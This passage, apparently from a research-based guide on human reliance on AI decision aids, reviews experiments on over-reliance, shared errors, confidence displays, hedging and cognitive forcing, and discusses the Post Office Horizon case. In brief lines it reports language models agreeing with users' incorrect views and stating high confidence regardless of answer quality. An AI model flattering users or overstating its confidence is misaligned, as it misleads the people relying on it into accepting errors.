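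These experiments measured how confident an agent seemed, not whether people would follow it. Faster answers also may not always look better. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* points out that users may take a pause as a sign that the AI is "thinking". An assessor could settle the question for a particular aid by showing the same answers after random delays and counting how many wrong ones people accept at each delay.

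Advice can also seem better because the adviser shares the user's values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that fitted the participant's values and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the other option.

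Participants chose to ask the third adviser most often, 40% of the time. So they weren't simply looking for someone to confirm their decision. However, the researchers had inferred that decision from the questionnaire, and some participants may have disagreed with it. When participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, their preference shifted towards the adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons. For a consultation, 12% wanted none of the three advisers, compared with 38% for letting an adviser act on their behalf.

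People who prefer advisers with similar values make a mistake if they also trust those advisers more on matters of fact. Suppose an adviser says that family comes first and then misstates a job's salary. A user who shares that value has no more reason than anyone else to believe the figure, but she may be less likely to check it. The experiment didn't test whether this happens.

### When agreement adds nothing

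When a decision aid reaches the same answer as its user, the agreement can seem to confirm that answer. But it is weaker evidence if the aid and the user tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a doctor and a program each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64 of every 100 cases and both are wrong in 4, so they agree in 68 cases and are right in 94% of those. If their errors are identical, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time, so the doctor learns nothing from the program. An agreement looks the same to her in both situations.

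Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If both are wrong in a share w of all cases, they are right in (0.6 + w)/(0.6 + 2w) of the cases where they agree. For example, if w is 10%, they are right in 87.5% of those cases.

This difference can change whether a check is worth doing. If a wrong decision costs 100 and a check catches 80% of errors, the check is worth 4.7 under the checking rule when agreement is right 94% of the time, and 16 when it is right 80% of the time. A doctor who wrongly assumed independence would value the check at 4.7 and skip it if it cost 10, although it was worth 16.

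*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an early version of this theory from researchers at MIT, models a person who mistakes agreement for independent confirmation. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) develop the model further in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. The person and the AI each see a set of clues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person combines the two sets of evidence by adding their log-odds, which is the same as multiplying their odds.

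In the example, the doctor's own evidence gives 4 to 1 odds that her answer is right. If the program has equally strong, independent evidence for the same answer, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If it has only seen the same clues, the odds are still 4 to 1, but a doctor who neglects the overlap multiplies the odds anyway and feels 94% sure. In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, compares this to an echo chamber.

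Counting all the evidence twice makes her too confident but doesn't change her answer, because the evidence still favours the same side. Her answer can change if she counts only some of it twice. Suppose she has ten equally informative clues and is right 80% of the time, and the AI has only four of the same ten. If she gives the AI's evidence full weight, she counts those four clues twice, and by Kong and colleagues' formula her accuracy drops to about 79%. The drop is never more than about 1.4 percentage points, however many of her clues the AI shares. In a case like this, neglecting the overlap distorts her confidence far more than it lowers her accuracy, but her confidence also determines whether she asks for another opinion.

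A more capable AI can make a person who overlooks shared evidence less accurate, because it gives her more evidence to count twice. In the model, this can happen when λ, the share of the AI's clues she already has, is greater than 1 − β/2, where β is the weight she gives to the AI's evidence. Kong and colleagues call β "trust", but it is closer to reliance because it describes what people do with advice. If she gives the AI's evidence full weight (β = 1), the threshold is half of its clues. If she gives it a quarter of the weight it deserves, the threshold rises to 87.5%. Giving the AI too little weight can therefore partly protect her.

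### Too much weight or too little?

Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Help from AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. But people gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the weight an ideal user would, and GPT-4o alone did better than people who used it. In a simulation, correcting this weight raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with Llama.

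The overlap in these data was too small to show whether people allowed for it, so the data don't confirm correlation neglect. Kong and colleagues assume it based on other research on beliefs.

These people appear to have underused AI, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues' participants followed almost all of its advice. The model may explain both results. Suppose an AI's answer has a 95% chance of being right, or odds of 19 to 1, and a person gives it a weight of 0.285. The odds become 19^0.285, or about 2.3 to 1. If she has no idea of the answer, she will still choose the AI's. If she is 80% sure of a different answer, her own odds are 4 to 1, so she will reject advice she ought to accept. A person who gives AI too little weight can thus follow it nearly every time on obscure questions about films, yet reject it too often on subjects she knows something about.

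This explanation can't account for all of the film results. If people gave the AI little weight, they should also have been unsure of the answers they copied, yet they rated their confidence at 76 out of 100. They may have given the AI more weight than the people in ChatBench did, or the fluent answer may have made them feel sure for some other reason.

An assessor who has people's first answers and the correct answers can measure shared errors directly. In the earlier bank example, an analyst was right on about 73% of 300 payments and the program on 80%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 16 payments. They were both wrong on 20, which is close enough that the bank could treat their agreement as nearly independent evidence, though it could not have done so if they had both been wrong on 50.

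A researcher has to collect people's first answers before the aid has access to them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which language models agreed with users whose stated views were incorrect. If a doctor tells a chatbot her diagnosis and then asks for its opinion, it may just repeat hers.

### Preferring human advice but following AI

AI advice also influences people who would rather have advice from a human. Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a series of investment experiments that Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, ran with more than 1,250 participants. Participants first said whether they preferred advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. They then made an investment decision, received a recommendation from one or the other at random, and could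 change their decision before they won or lost real money. Advice from AI changed their decisions about as much as advice from humans did.

The project seems to have begun with two experiments that Musso and Kappes (2023) presented on a poster. Participants played an investment game with AI or human advice. One experiment had 138 people play 32 rounds, and the other had 578 people play 26 rounds.

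Kappes and colleagues compare the result to learning styles, where a person may prefer to watch a video but learn more from a text. Attitudes to AI may therefore affect whom people ask for advice more than what they do with it. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, a field experiment at a bank, fits this view. Involving a human adviser made AI investment advice more appealing to customers, largely because of how they felt about it. Kappes and colleagues assigned the adviser at random, so nobody could avoid the AI, whereas at work a person who dislikes an aid may never open it.

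Being influenced equally by AI and human advice isn't necessarily a mistake, because the AI's advice may have been as good as the humans'. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) gives clearer evidence of harm. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people who chose that fund by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants were told that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive had significantly less influence.

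### Misplaced trust, or reliance without trust?

A person who follows wrong advice may trust the aid more than it deserves, or she may rely on it without trusting it. The investment experiments by Kappes and colleagues look like the second case, but participants who preferred human advice may still have trusted AI. Someone who rates her trust in a human adviser at 6 out of 7 and in an AI at 5 trusts both. According to Ракурс, the researchers believe people accept AI suggestions regardless of how much they trust AI. If the participants with the least trust in AI changed their decisions as much as those with the most, then some of them relied on it without trusting it. An investor with no strong view of her own could sensibly do this, since even advice she doubts may be better than a guess.

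Misplaced trust fits Shaw and Nave's results better, because people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong advice. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't measure trust, so their participants may have trusted the AI, found it easier to commit themselves with an answer to hand, or stopped noticing their own doubts because the answer was fluent. The high confidence ratings suggest that people believed what they wrote and weren't just copying answers to finish sooner. But people can believe an answer because it sounds right, without having any view of the system that produced it.

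An experiment could separate these explanations by measuring people's trust in the aid before they see any advice, then making the advice right or wrong at random. If people with little trust follow wrong advice as often as people with a lot, trust isn't the reason they follow it. A hospital could then persuade its doctors to trust a program less, and they would still make the same mistakes.

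## Assessing trust at work when others bear the loss

In many experiments on advice, participants who follow a wrong answer lose their own money or get their own puzzle wrong. At work, someone else usually bears the loss. For example, if the doctor on night duty believes a report that wrongly rules out bleeding, the patient may die.

In laboratory studies, the same participant tends to trust the aid, decide what to do with its advice, and suffer if the decision is wrong. At work, different people fill these three roles. In the hospital, managers trusted the program enough to buy it and to leave the night shift without a radiologist. The doctor decides what to do with the program's advice, whether or not she shares their trust. The patient bears most of the loss if she is wrong, and he may not know that a program read his scan.

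### Whose loss the user has in mind

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the United States. A doctor who makes such an error may feel terrible and face a complaint or a lawsuit, but she loses much less than the patient does. She also has worries that the patient doesn't share, such as that waking the radiologist for nothing will annoy him and make the people in the waiting room wait longer.

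The result of the checking rule depends on whose loss is used. In the head-scan example, the radiologist finds one missed bleed for every 250 clear reports he reads, so an extra reading is worth 1/250 of the loss from a missed bleed. Suppose getting a reading takes 1 unit of effort and the losses are as follows.

| Whose loss | Loss from a missed bleed | Value of one reading |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's | 5,000 | 20 |
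| The doctor's, if she has to answer for the miss | 1,000 | 4 |
| The doctor's, if following the program is a full defence | 100 | 0.4 |

A doctor who considered only her own losses would ask for a reading in the second case and not in the third, even though she trusts the program equally in both and the patient is in the same danger. Most doctors also care about their patients, so the real difference should be smaller, but an assessor can't assume it is zero.

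If a questionnaire measures perceived risk by asking how risky it is to follow the program, one doctor may think of the patient bleeding and another of a complaint against her. A doctor who rates the risk as low may mean only that nobody will blame her. Separate questions about harm to the patient and trouble for the doctor would show which risk she means.

### Clinicians given right and wrong advice

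Early evidence from radiology was discouraging about doctors' ability to resist wrong advice, even though they might be expected to resist it better than lay people do because they know the subject and are used to being responsible for others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

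Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group's accuracy fell by 37 percentage points. These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. The opening run of correct answers also misled them, because an aid that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. Still, they could have checked each suggestion against the mammogram in front of them.

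A later randomised experiment also found a large difference by experience. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) at two levels of training. They read invented cases with a patient's history and a written description of mammogram or ultrasound findings. The researchers varied the AI's risk estimates to study automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. More training strongly protected against this bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If the AI misled the less-trained residents half of the time, for example, this would mean that it misled the others about 8% of the time. With only 20 residents, the true effect could be much smaller. The residents also read descriptions instead of images, so the experiment can't show whether more training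 helps a doctor see on a scan what the AI has missed.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation in which wrong AI recommendations made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI. According to the summary, correct recommendations raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. This figure probably refers to odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. A tenfold rise in odds would take someone from 50% to 91%. The same article cites evidence that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Doctors may therefore be least likely to catch the AI's errors when patients have the most obscure problems.

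Doctors also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians (26 fully qualified and 24 residents) had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Nobody had planted errors in its answers, so the physicians would probably have done better to use more of them.

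Written cases give doctors all the facts at once. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to ordinary practice by testing an AI system that made suggestions while the doctor was still talking to a simulated patient. This randomised study also reported a sign of over-reliance. A wrong suggestion could do more damage during a consultation than in a written case, because it might lead the doctor to skip the question that would have exposed the error.

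Hospitals and patients may judge such results differently. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. A hospital that compares its doctors before and after buying a program will probably see an improvement and be satisfied, but a patient would want to know whether the doctor or the program alone would have done better than the two together.

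None of these simulations could harm a patient or end a doctor's career. They combine the first two roles and leave the third unfilled. In real practice, doctors might check more than they do in a simulation because they are responsible for the outcome, or less because other patients are waiting.

### The Post Office and its Horizon system

The UK Post Office's use of Horizon, its branch accounting system, shows how much harm can result when the organisation relying on a system doesn't bear the losses. Horizon's faults were ordinary software defects, and it is not an AI system. But Post Office managers and investigators treated its figures much as people treat advice from a decision aid, and used them to decide who owed money and whom to prosecute.

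Postmasters run Post Office branches under contract. If Horizon showed that a branch should have had more cash than it held, the Post Office called the difference a shortfall and held the postmaster liable for it. The Post Office began installing Horizon in about September 1999 and had it in every branch by early 2002.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a statutory public inquiry, found that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, had discovered before the roll-out that Horizon could show false losses or gains. It also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known this. Yet for practical purposes the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". It asserted in its prosecutions, openly or by implication, that the data was wholly reliable.

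Some Post Office staff may have believed what it told the courts, while others knew better. An organisation can keep asserting a belief that many of its own people don't hold, so it isn't quite right to say that the Post Office trusted Horizon too much. Exactly who knew what is a matter for the other five volumes of the report. In July 2026 the chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that they were still "some months away".

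The losses fell on postmasters, their staff and their families. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people in cases that used Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted. Thousands of others were held responsible for losses that had never happened. People went to prison, went bankrupt or lost their homes. The families of 13 people who died by suicide attribute the deaths to Horizon. The inquiry's chair could not make a definitive finding but does not rule this out. Over 14,000 claimants had received about £1,731 million in compensation by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

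Like the pump monitor in the earlier example, Horizon could have been right nearly all the time even if many of the shortfalls it reported were false. If 10 of 10,000 postmasters steal from their branches in a year and Horizon wrongly reports a large shortfall at 10 other branches, half of the postmasters it appears to incriminate are innocent. A good overall record therefore could not justify treating each shortfall as theft. The Post Office also could not have assumed that every shortfall was false, since some came from mistakes by postmasters or their staff.

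### Why postmasters could not correct the error

Postmasters began complaining about false data almost as soon as Horizon arrived. Jacqueline McDonald, who ran a branch in Oxfordshire, made 256 calls to the Post Office's Helpdesk about transactions and balancing before an audit led to her suspension. She says she never got meaningful help. According to the family of Martin Griffiths, a postmaster in Ellesmere Port, the Helpdesk made him feel that he was the only one with such problems. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry heard the same complaint from many postmasters. These accounts come from those who suffered, and the Post Office did not challenge them at the hearings, but the reports of isolation are consistent.

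That isolation mattered because one unexplained shortfall is weak evidence of a software fault. The postmaster could have miscounted, or an assistant could have stolen the money. Hundreds of similar shortfalls at unconnected branches are much stronger evidence, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see them together.

An audit did not help either, because counting the cash in a branch and comparing it with Horizon's figure can't show whether the figure is right. Christopher Trousdale, who became a postmaster at 19, knew that the auditors would find a shortfall and hoped they would correct the system's errors. They found £7,846.34 missing, and the Post Office suspended him and took his keys the same day.

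Repayments and guilty pleas were also unreliable evidence that the losses were real. Many postmasters paid the shortfalls, often with their families' savings, and payment could be mistaken for an admission. Lawyers could tell a client that a conviction for theft would probably mean immediate prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting would probably mean a suspended or community sentence, so an innocent person had good reason to plead guilty. Janine Powell, a postmistress in Devon, refused to plead guilty to false accounting because she could not accept that she had done anything wrong. She was convicted of theft at trial and received an 18-month sentence.

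A postmaster convicted of dishonesty was also a less credible witness against the system. Overcoming this took a group action by about 555 claimants. In 2019, some twenty years after the roll-out, a High Court judge accepted their main arguments, and appeal courts began to quash convictions the following year. Police are still preparing evidence for prosecutors to consider. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that they have interviewed 12 of the 15 suspects.

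### How workplace rules produce reliance without trust

Postmasters who had stopped trusting Horizon kept using it every day because they could not run a branch without it. A survey would have shown their distrust, while the system's records would have shown complete reliance. Most workplaces are less extreme, but a rule about blame can also make use a poor measure of trust.

Let p be the probability, in the user's own opinion, that a piece of advice is right. Suppose that she personally loses F if she follows wrong advice and O if she overrides right advice, and that every override costs her J in forms and explanations. Following the advice then costs her (1 − p)F on average, and overriding it costs her pO + J. Following is better for her when

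p > (F − J) / (F + O).

If her penalty for either mistake is 40 and she doesn't have to justify overrides, she should follow advice that she thinks is more than 50% likely to be right. If her employer then treats following the aid as approved procedure, so that F falls to 10, and requires a written reason for every override, so that J is 5, the threshold drops to 10%. She would then protect herself by following advice that she thinks is 80% likely to be wrong. Trust in the aid would not explain her choice, and neither would the harm to the patient or customer, which the formula leaves out.

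The same formula fits the Post Office's position in the early years. When the Post Office acted on a false shortfall, the postmaster paid, but when it dismissed a real one, it lost the money itself. With F close to zero, acting on Horizon's figures was financially worthwhile however unreliable they were. The organisation therefore had little financial reason to find out how often Horizon was wrong until the victims went to court, though this doesn't prove that anyone there reasoned this way.

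A heavy workload can leave people no choice about whether to rely on a program. Suppose a radiologist can read 60 scans properly in a shift. If her hospital buys a program and raises her quota to 90, she has to accept its results for at least 30 scans without checking them, or give every scan less attention than it needs. A manager who looked at the logs might conclude that she had come to trust the program, though the quota alone could explain her reliance on it.

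Some experimental evidence, though not from workplaces, suggests that trust and reliance can change by different amounts. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies of people using AI advice in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. In one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, people's trust fell after the AI made errors, but their reliance fell less. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk affected people's stated trust more than their behavior. These comparisons are rough because trust ratings and reliance have no common unit. The results at least suggest that people can keep relying on an aid after losing some of their trust in it, even with no employer telling them to. Measuring directly how much rules about blame and overrides add to this would require a trial that varied the rules, for instance by requiring a written reason for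 overrides on some wards and not on others.

### When responsibility leads to more checking

Professionals can reply that this picture is too gloomy, because training and accountability exist to make people careful with other people's lives. Some evidence supports them. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review mentioned earlier, describes a study in which pilots with about 440 hours of flying experience detected more automation failures than non-pilots did. The mammogram study and the experiment with radiology residents also found that experience protected people.

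The formula also supports the idea that accountability can help. If the doctor has to answer for following wrong advice, F rises. With F at 100, O at 40 and no forms to fill in, she should follow advice only if she thinks it more than 71% likely to be right, and she has more reason to check when she is unsure. But if her employer holds her to account for departing from the aid, O rises instead, which has the opposite effect.

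Accountability can also go too far. If F is 100 and O is 10, the threshold is 91%. A doctor who thought a clear report was 85% likely to be right would then keep the patient in hospital to protect herself, and healthy patients would take beds from those who need them.

Professionals also do not always behave as they expect to. The same review describes a simulation in which pilots received a false automated alert to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they insisted in interviews that they would not do so in response to such an alert. Interviews alone would have misled an assessor about how these pilots would act.

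The Horizon case also suggests that accountability is likely to improve decisions only when the person who answers for an error can detect it and act on what she finds. Postmasters had to repay every shortfall, and people like McDonald tried hard to find out what was wrong. Their efforts did little good because they couldn't examine the software or overrule its figures. The people who could have ordered a proper investigation did not have to pay for the errors.

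### What to record about each role

An assessor should begin by naming the people in each role, since an aid may have several groups of users and harm people who never see it.

The assessor should ask people who trust the aid how many errors they expect in 1,000 cases and what they base that number on. The managers who bought a scan program may rely on the maker's tests, while the doctors may rely on what they saw last month, so she should question the two groups separately and ask both what evidence would change their minds. She should also compare the organisation's public statements about the aid with its internal records of faults.

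An assessor should record what advice the decision-makers saw, whether they checked it, how long they had, and whether they overrode it. She also needs to know what consequences they face for each kind of mistake and for overriding the advice. Written policy may not show this, because a hospital can permit overrides while its senior doctors complain about every one. Staff will probably be more honest in anonymous interviews. If people often follow advice they privately doubt, the employer should first change the rules or the workload. The next section covers other ways to reduce over-reliance.

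The assessor should record what the people who bear the loss stand to lose and whether they know that an aid influenced the decision. She should find out whether they can see the data behind the decision and take a dispute to someone who has independent evidence and the power to reverse it. She should also count complaints across the whole organisation, including those that staff dismissed as user error, and have someone investigate a random sample using records that don't come from the aid. For a branch accounting system, that could mean comparing its entries with bank records and customers' receipts. A low number of complaints is reassuring only if people know whom to complain to and aren't afraid to complain.

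## Helping people rely on correct advice and reject wrong advice

People follow wrong advice for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. An aid may not show how uncertain its answers are, so users can't tell which ones to doubt. Users may have doubts but not stop to check. They may also misjudge what the aid does well and badly.

A good remedy improves discrimination, the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Researchers often count a remedy as a success if people accept less wrong advice, but this can happen because people accept less advice of every kind. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of every 100 cases, and a new warning label makes people reject an extra 10% of its right answers and an extra 10% of its wrong ones. They reject 9 more right answers and 1 more wrong one, so over-reliance falls but their decisions get worse.

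### Confidence scores

When a confidence score is calibrated, answers scored at 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a simulated assistant whose scores are too high. By its formula, answers scored at 95% are right 80% of the time on average, and answers scored at 80% are right 70% of the time.

Suppose a bank's fraud program overstates its confidence in the same way. A wrong decision costs $100, and phoning the customer costs $6 and catches 80% of errors. By the checking rule, a call about a payment scored at 95% is worth $4 if the score is accurate, so an analyst who believes the score won't phone. She expects 5 errors in 100 such payments, but there are 20, so each call is really worth $16, and phoning would have caught 16 of the errors. For payments scored at 80%, the overstatement does no harm, because a call is worth more than $6 whether or not the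 score is accurate.

An AI that overstates its confidence can occasionally help people make more accurate decisions, as in a 2022 study cited by *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025). This could happen when people rely too little on a good aid, but the overstatement would presumably also lead them to accept more of its errors. The 2025 paper itself reports better decisions when the researchers adjusted a calibrated score for the way people misjudge probabilities.

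Calibration doesn't guarantee that a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. In some of the datasets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. A badly calibrated score can still separate right answers from wrong ones. *Learning to Trust* (2026) used scores designed so that the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low, and an ideal observer who knew this pattern could have told them apart 97% of the time.

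Even a good confidence score helps only if people have a better way to decide the cases where the AI's confidence is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores did not improve decisions, because people also struggled with those cases. A doctor who can't read a difficult scan gains little from learning that the program's confidence is low, unless she can ask a radiologist.

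### Decimals, traffic lights and highlighted words

Designers also have to choose how to display a score. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared decimals with traffic lights. Its 104 participants played customer-service staff. For each of ten emails, an AI ranked eight prepared replies by how likely they were to fit, and the participant chose one. The researchers told everyone that the AI's top choice was right 80% of the time. For two of the emails, the right reply was the AI's second choice.

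| | Score of the wrong reply | Score of the right reply | Lights (wrong, right) | Correct with decimals | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth email | 0.50 | 0.24 | Yellow, red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Ninth email | 0.57 | 0.43 | Yellow, yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light discouraged people from choosing the right reply to the sixth email, while the two yellow lights showed them that either reply to the ninth might fit. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw decimals did much better on the sixth email than on the ninth, even though the decimals favoured the wrong reply more strongly in the sixth. The ninth email may have been harder. The lights group also did worse on the fourth email, where the AI was right, and the researchers could not explain why.

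Across all ten emails, people chose the right reply 92% of the time with decimals and 91% with lights, and the two groups reported similar effort. Nobody worked without a display, so the experiment doesn't show whether either display helped.

An answer from a language model may contain many claims, some much less certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing people which parts are uncertain helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or a heat map that marked uncertain words in red.

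None of the displays detectably improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% with a single score to 66% with no display. Without a display, people agreed with 83% of the model's right answers and 52% of its wrong ones. With the heat map, those figures rose to 89% and 57%, so people relied on the model more but were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

People who saw scores for each step clicked on the model's links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these people judged the answer from the scores instead of looking for outside evidence. That is risky if the scores are too high, as those from language models often are. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good scores, so better scores might have led to better decisions.

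### Hedging in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that this suits people who already ask questions and read answers in ordinary language. In the best-known experiment on this, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half of the questions. One of these three groups saw only plain answers. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

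People got 64% of the questions right with plain answers, 73% with first-person hedges and 74% with no AI. With impersonal hedges, they got 68% right, which was not significantly better than with plain answers. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future, although people rated its trustworthiness about the same.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. Hedges probably helped people by prompting them to consult other sources. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

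Random hedges can help only if the AI is often wrong. First-person hedges lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 points when the AI was wrong. For impersonal hedges, the loss was about 12 points and the gain about 15. At these rates, random first-person hedges would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time, and impersonal ones would if it were right more than about 57% of the time. These figures are rough and come from an exploratory analysis, but an aid that is usually right clearly needs to hedge selectively.

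*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* is less favourable, reporting that hedges such as "I'm not sure" reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. Kim and colleagues' data partly support both conclusions. People in the first-person group did better than people who saw only plain answers, but were not detectably more accurate on hedged answers than on plain ones.

The exact wording of an answer's stated confidence strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". The figure for "I'm fairly sure it's" was 68%, although few speakers would intend a difference between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure". The published percentages are all multiples of 4, so each may come from only about 25 judgements, and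 small differences mean little.

Researchers have since studied whether language models hedge when they should. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models hedge little because they favour sounding helpful and decisive. Eikema and colleagues (2025) found that models hedge inconsistently, though further training helped. In a 2023 study, models stated an average confidence of 94% whatever the quality of their explanations. Models were also less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

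### Making people think before they accept

A user may have every reason to doubt an answer and still accept it without checking. Penalties for mistakes made people only slightly more careful in the experiments with film questions, so designers have tried interrupting them instead. Researchers call these interruptions cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose. Three forms are common:

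- The user gives her own answer before she sees the advice. If the two differ, she has a reason to look again. If they agree, the agreement is better evidence, because the advice hasn't influenced her answer.
- The aid delays its advice, for instance by 30 seconds. This gives the user time to form a view, but she can also spend the time looking at her phone.
- The aid asks for a comparison before she can accept, such as a reason why the advice might be wrong or another diagnosis that fits the symptoms.

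*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But in an experiment with 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who probably need the help most.

Users also tend to dislike cognitive forcing. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong relied less on wrong suggestions, but the most effective methods were often the ones they found frustrating or cumbersome. Too much disruption can also worsen users' performance.

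A prompt that takes 30 seconds per case adds over 8 hours of work across 1,000 cases. If it prevents 20 errors, that is 25 minutes of work per error prevented. If the aid makes only 5 errors in those 1,000 cases and the prompt prevents one of them, preventing that one error takes all of the 8-plus hours.

An initial answer can also make people reject good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to find the missing panels in visual patterns. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They got 37% right alone and 50% right after seeing the AI's answer, although they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Each extra point of confidence in their initial answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.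 Their initial confidence averaged 3.7, which was far too high given that most of their initial answers were wrong.

The alternative is to ask for human judgement only in doubtful cases. Cohen and colleagues gave 20 other people similar puzzles, with the AI's probability for each possible answer. The AI and the participants were each right on 60% of the puzzles. After the experiment, the researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if they had used the AI's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead of the next one, and the participant's answer otherwise. This rule would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than the participants did, but kept 95% of its right answers, compared with 76% for the participants. Nobody has shown that the same cut-off would work as well on new puzzles.

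### When explanations help

An explanation can make advice easier to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. In the checking rule, such an explanation lowers c, the effort of a check. For example, if a scan program marks where it detects a bleed, a doctor can check that spot in seconds. But if it reports no bleed, she has to look through all the images, because no single place can show that the program is right.

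Explanations can also increase acceptance of wrong advice. Fike and colleagues conclude that explanations affect reliance mainly when people can understand them and find them relevant and consistent with their own idea of how the system works. A wrong explanation can meet all three conditions. References have a similar weakness. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but also that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer.

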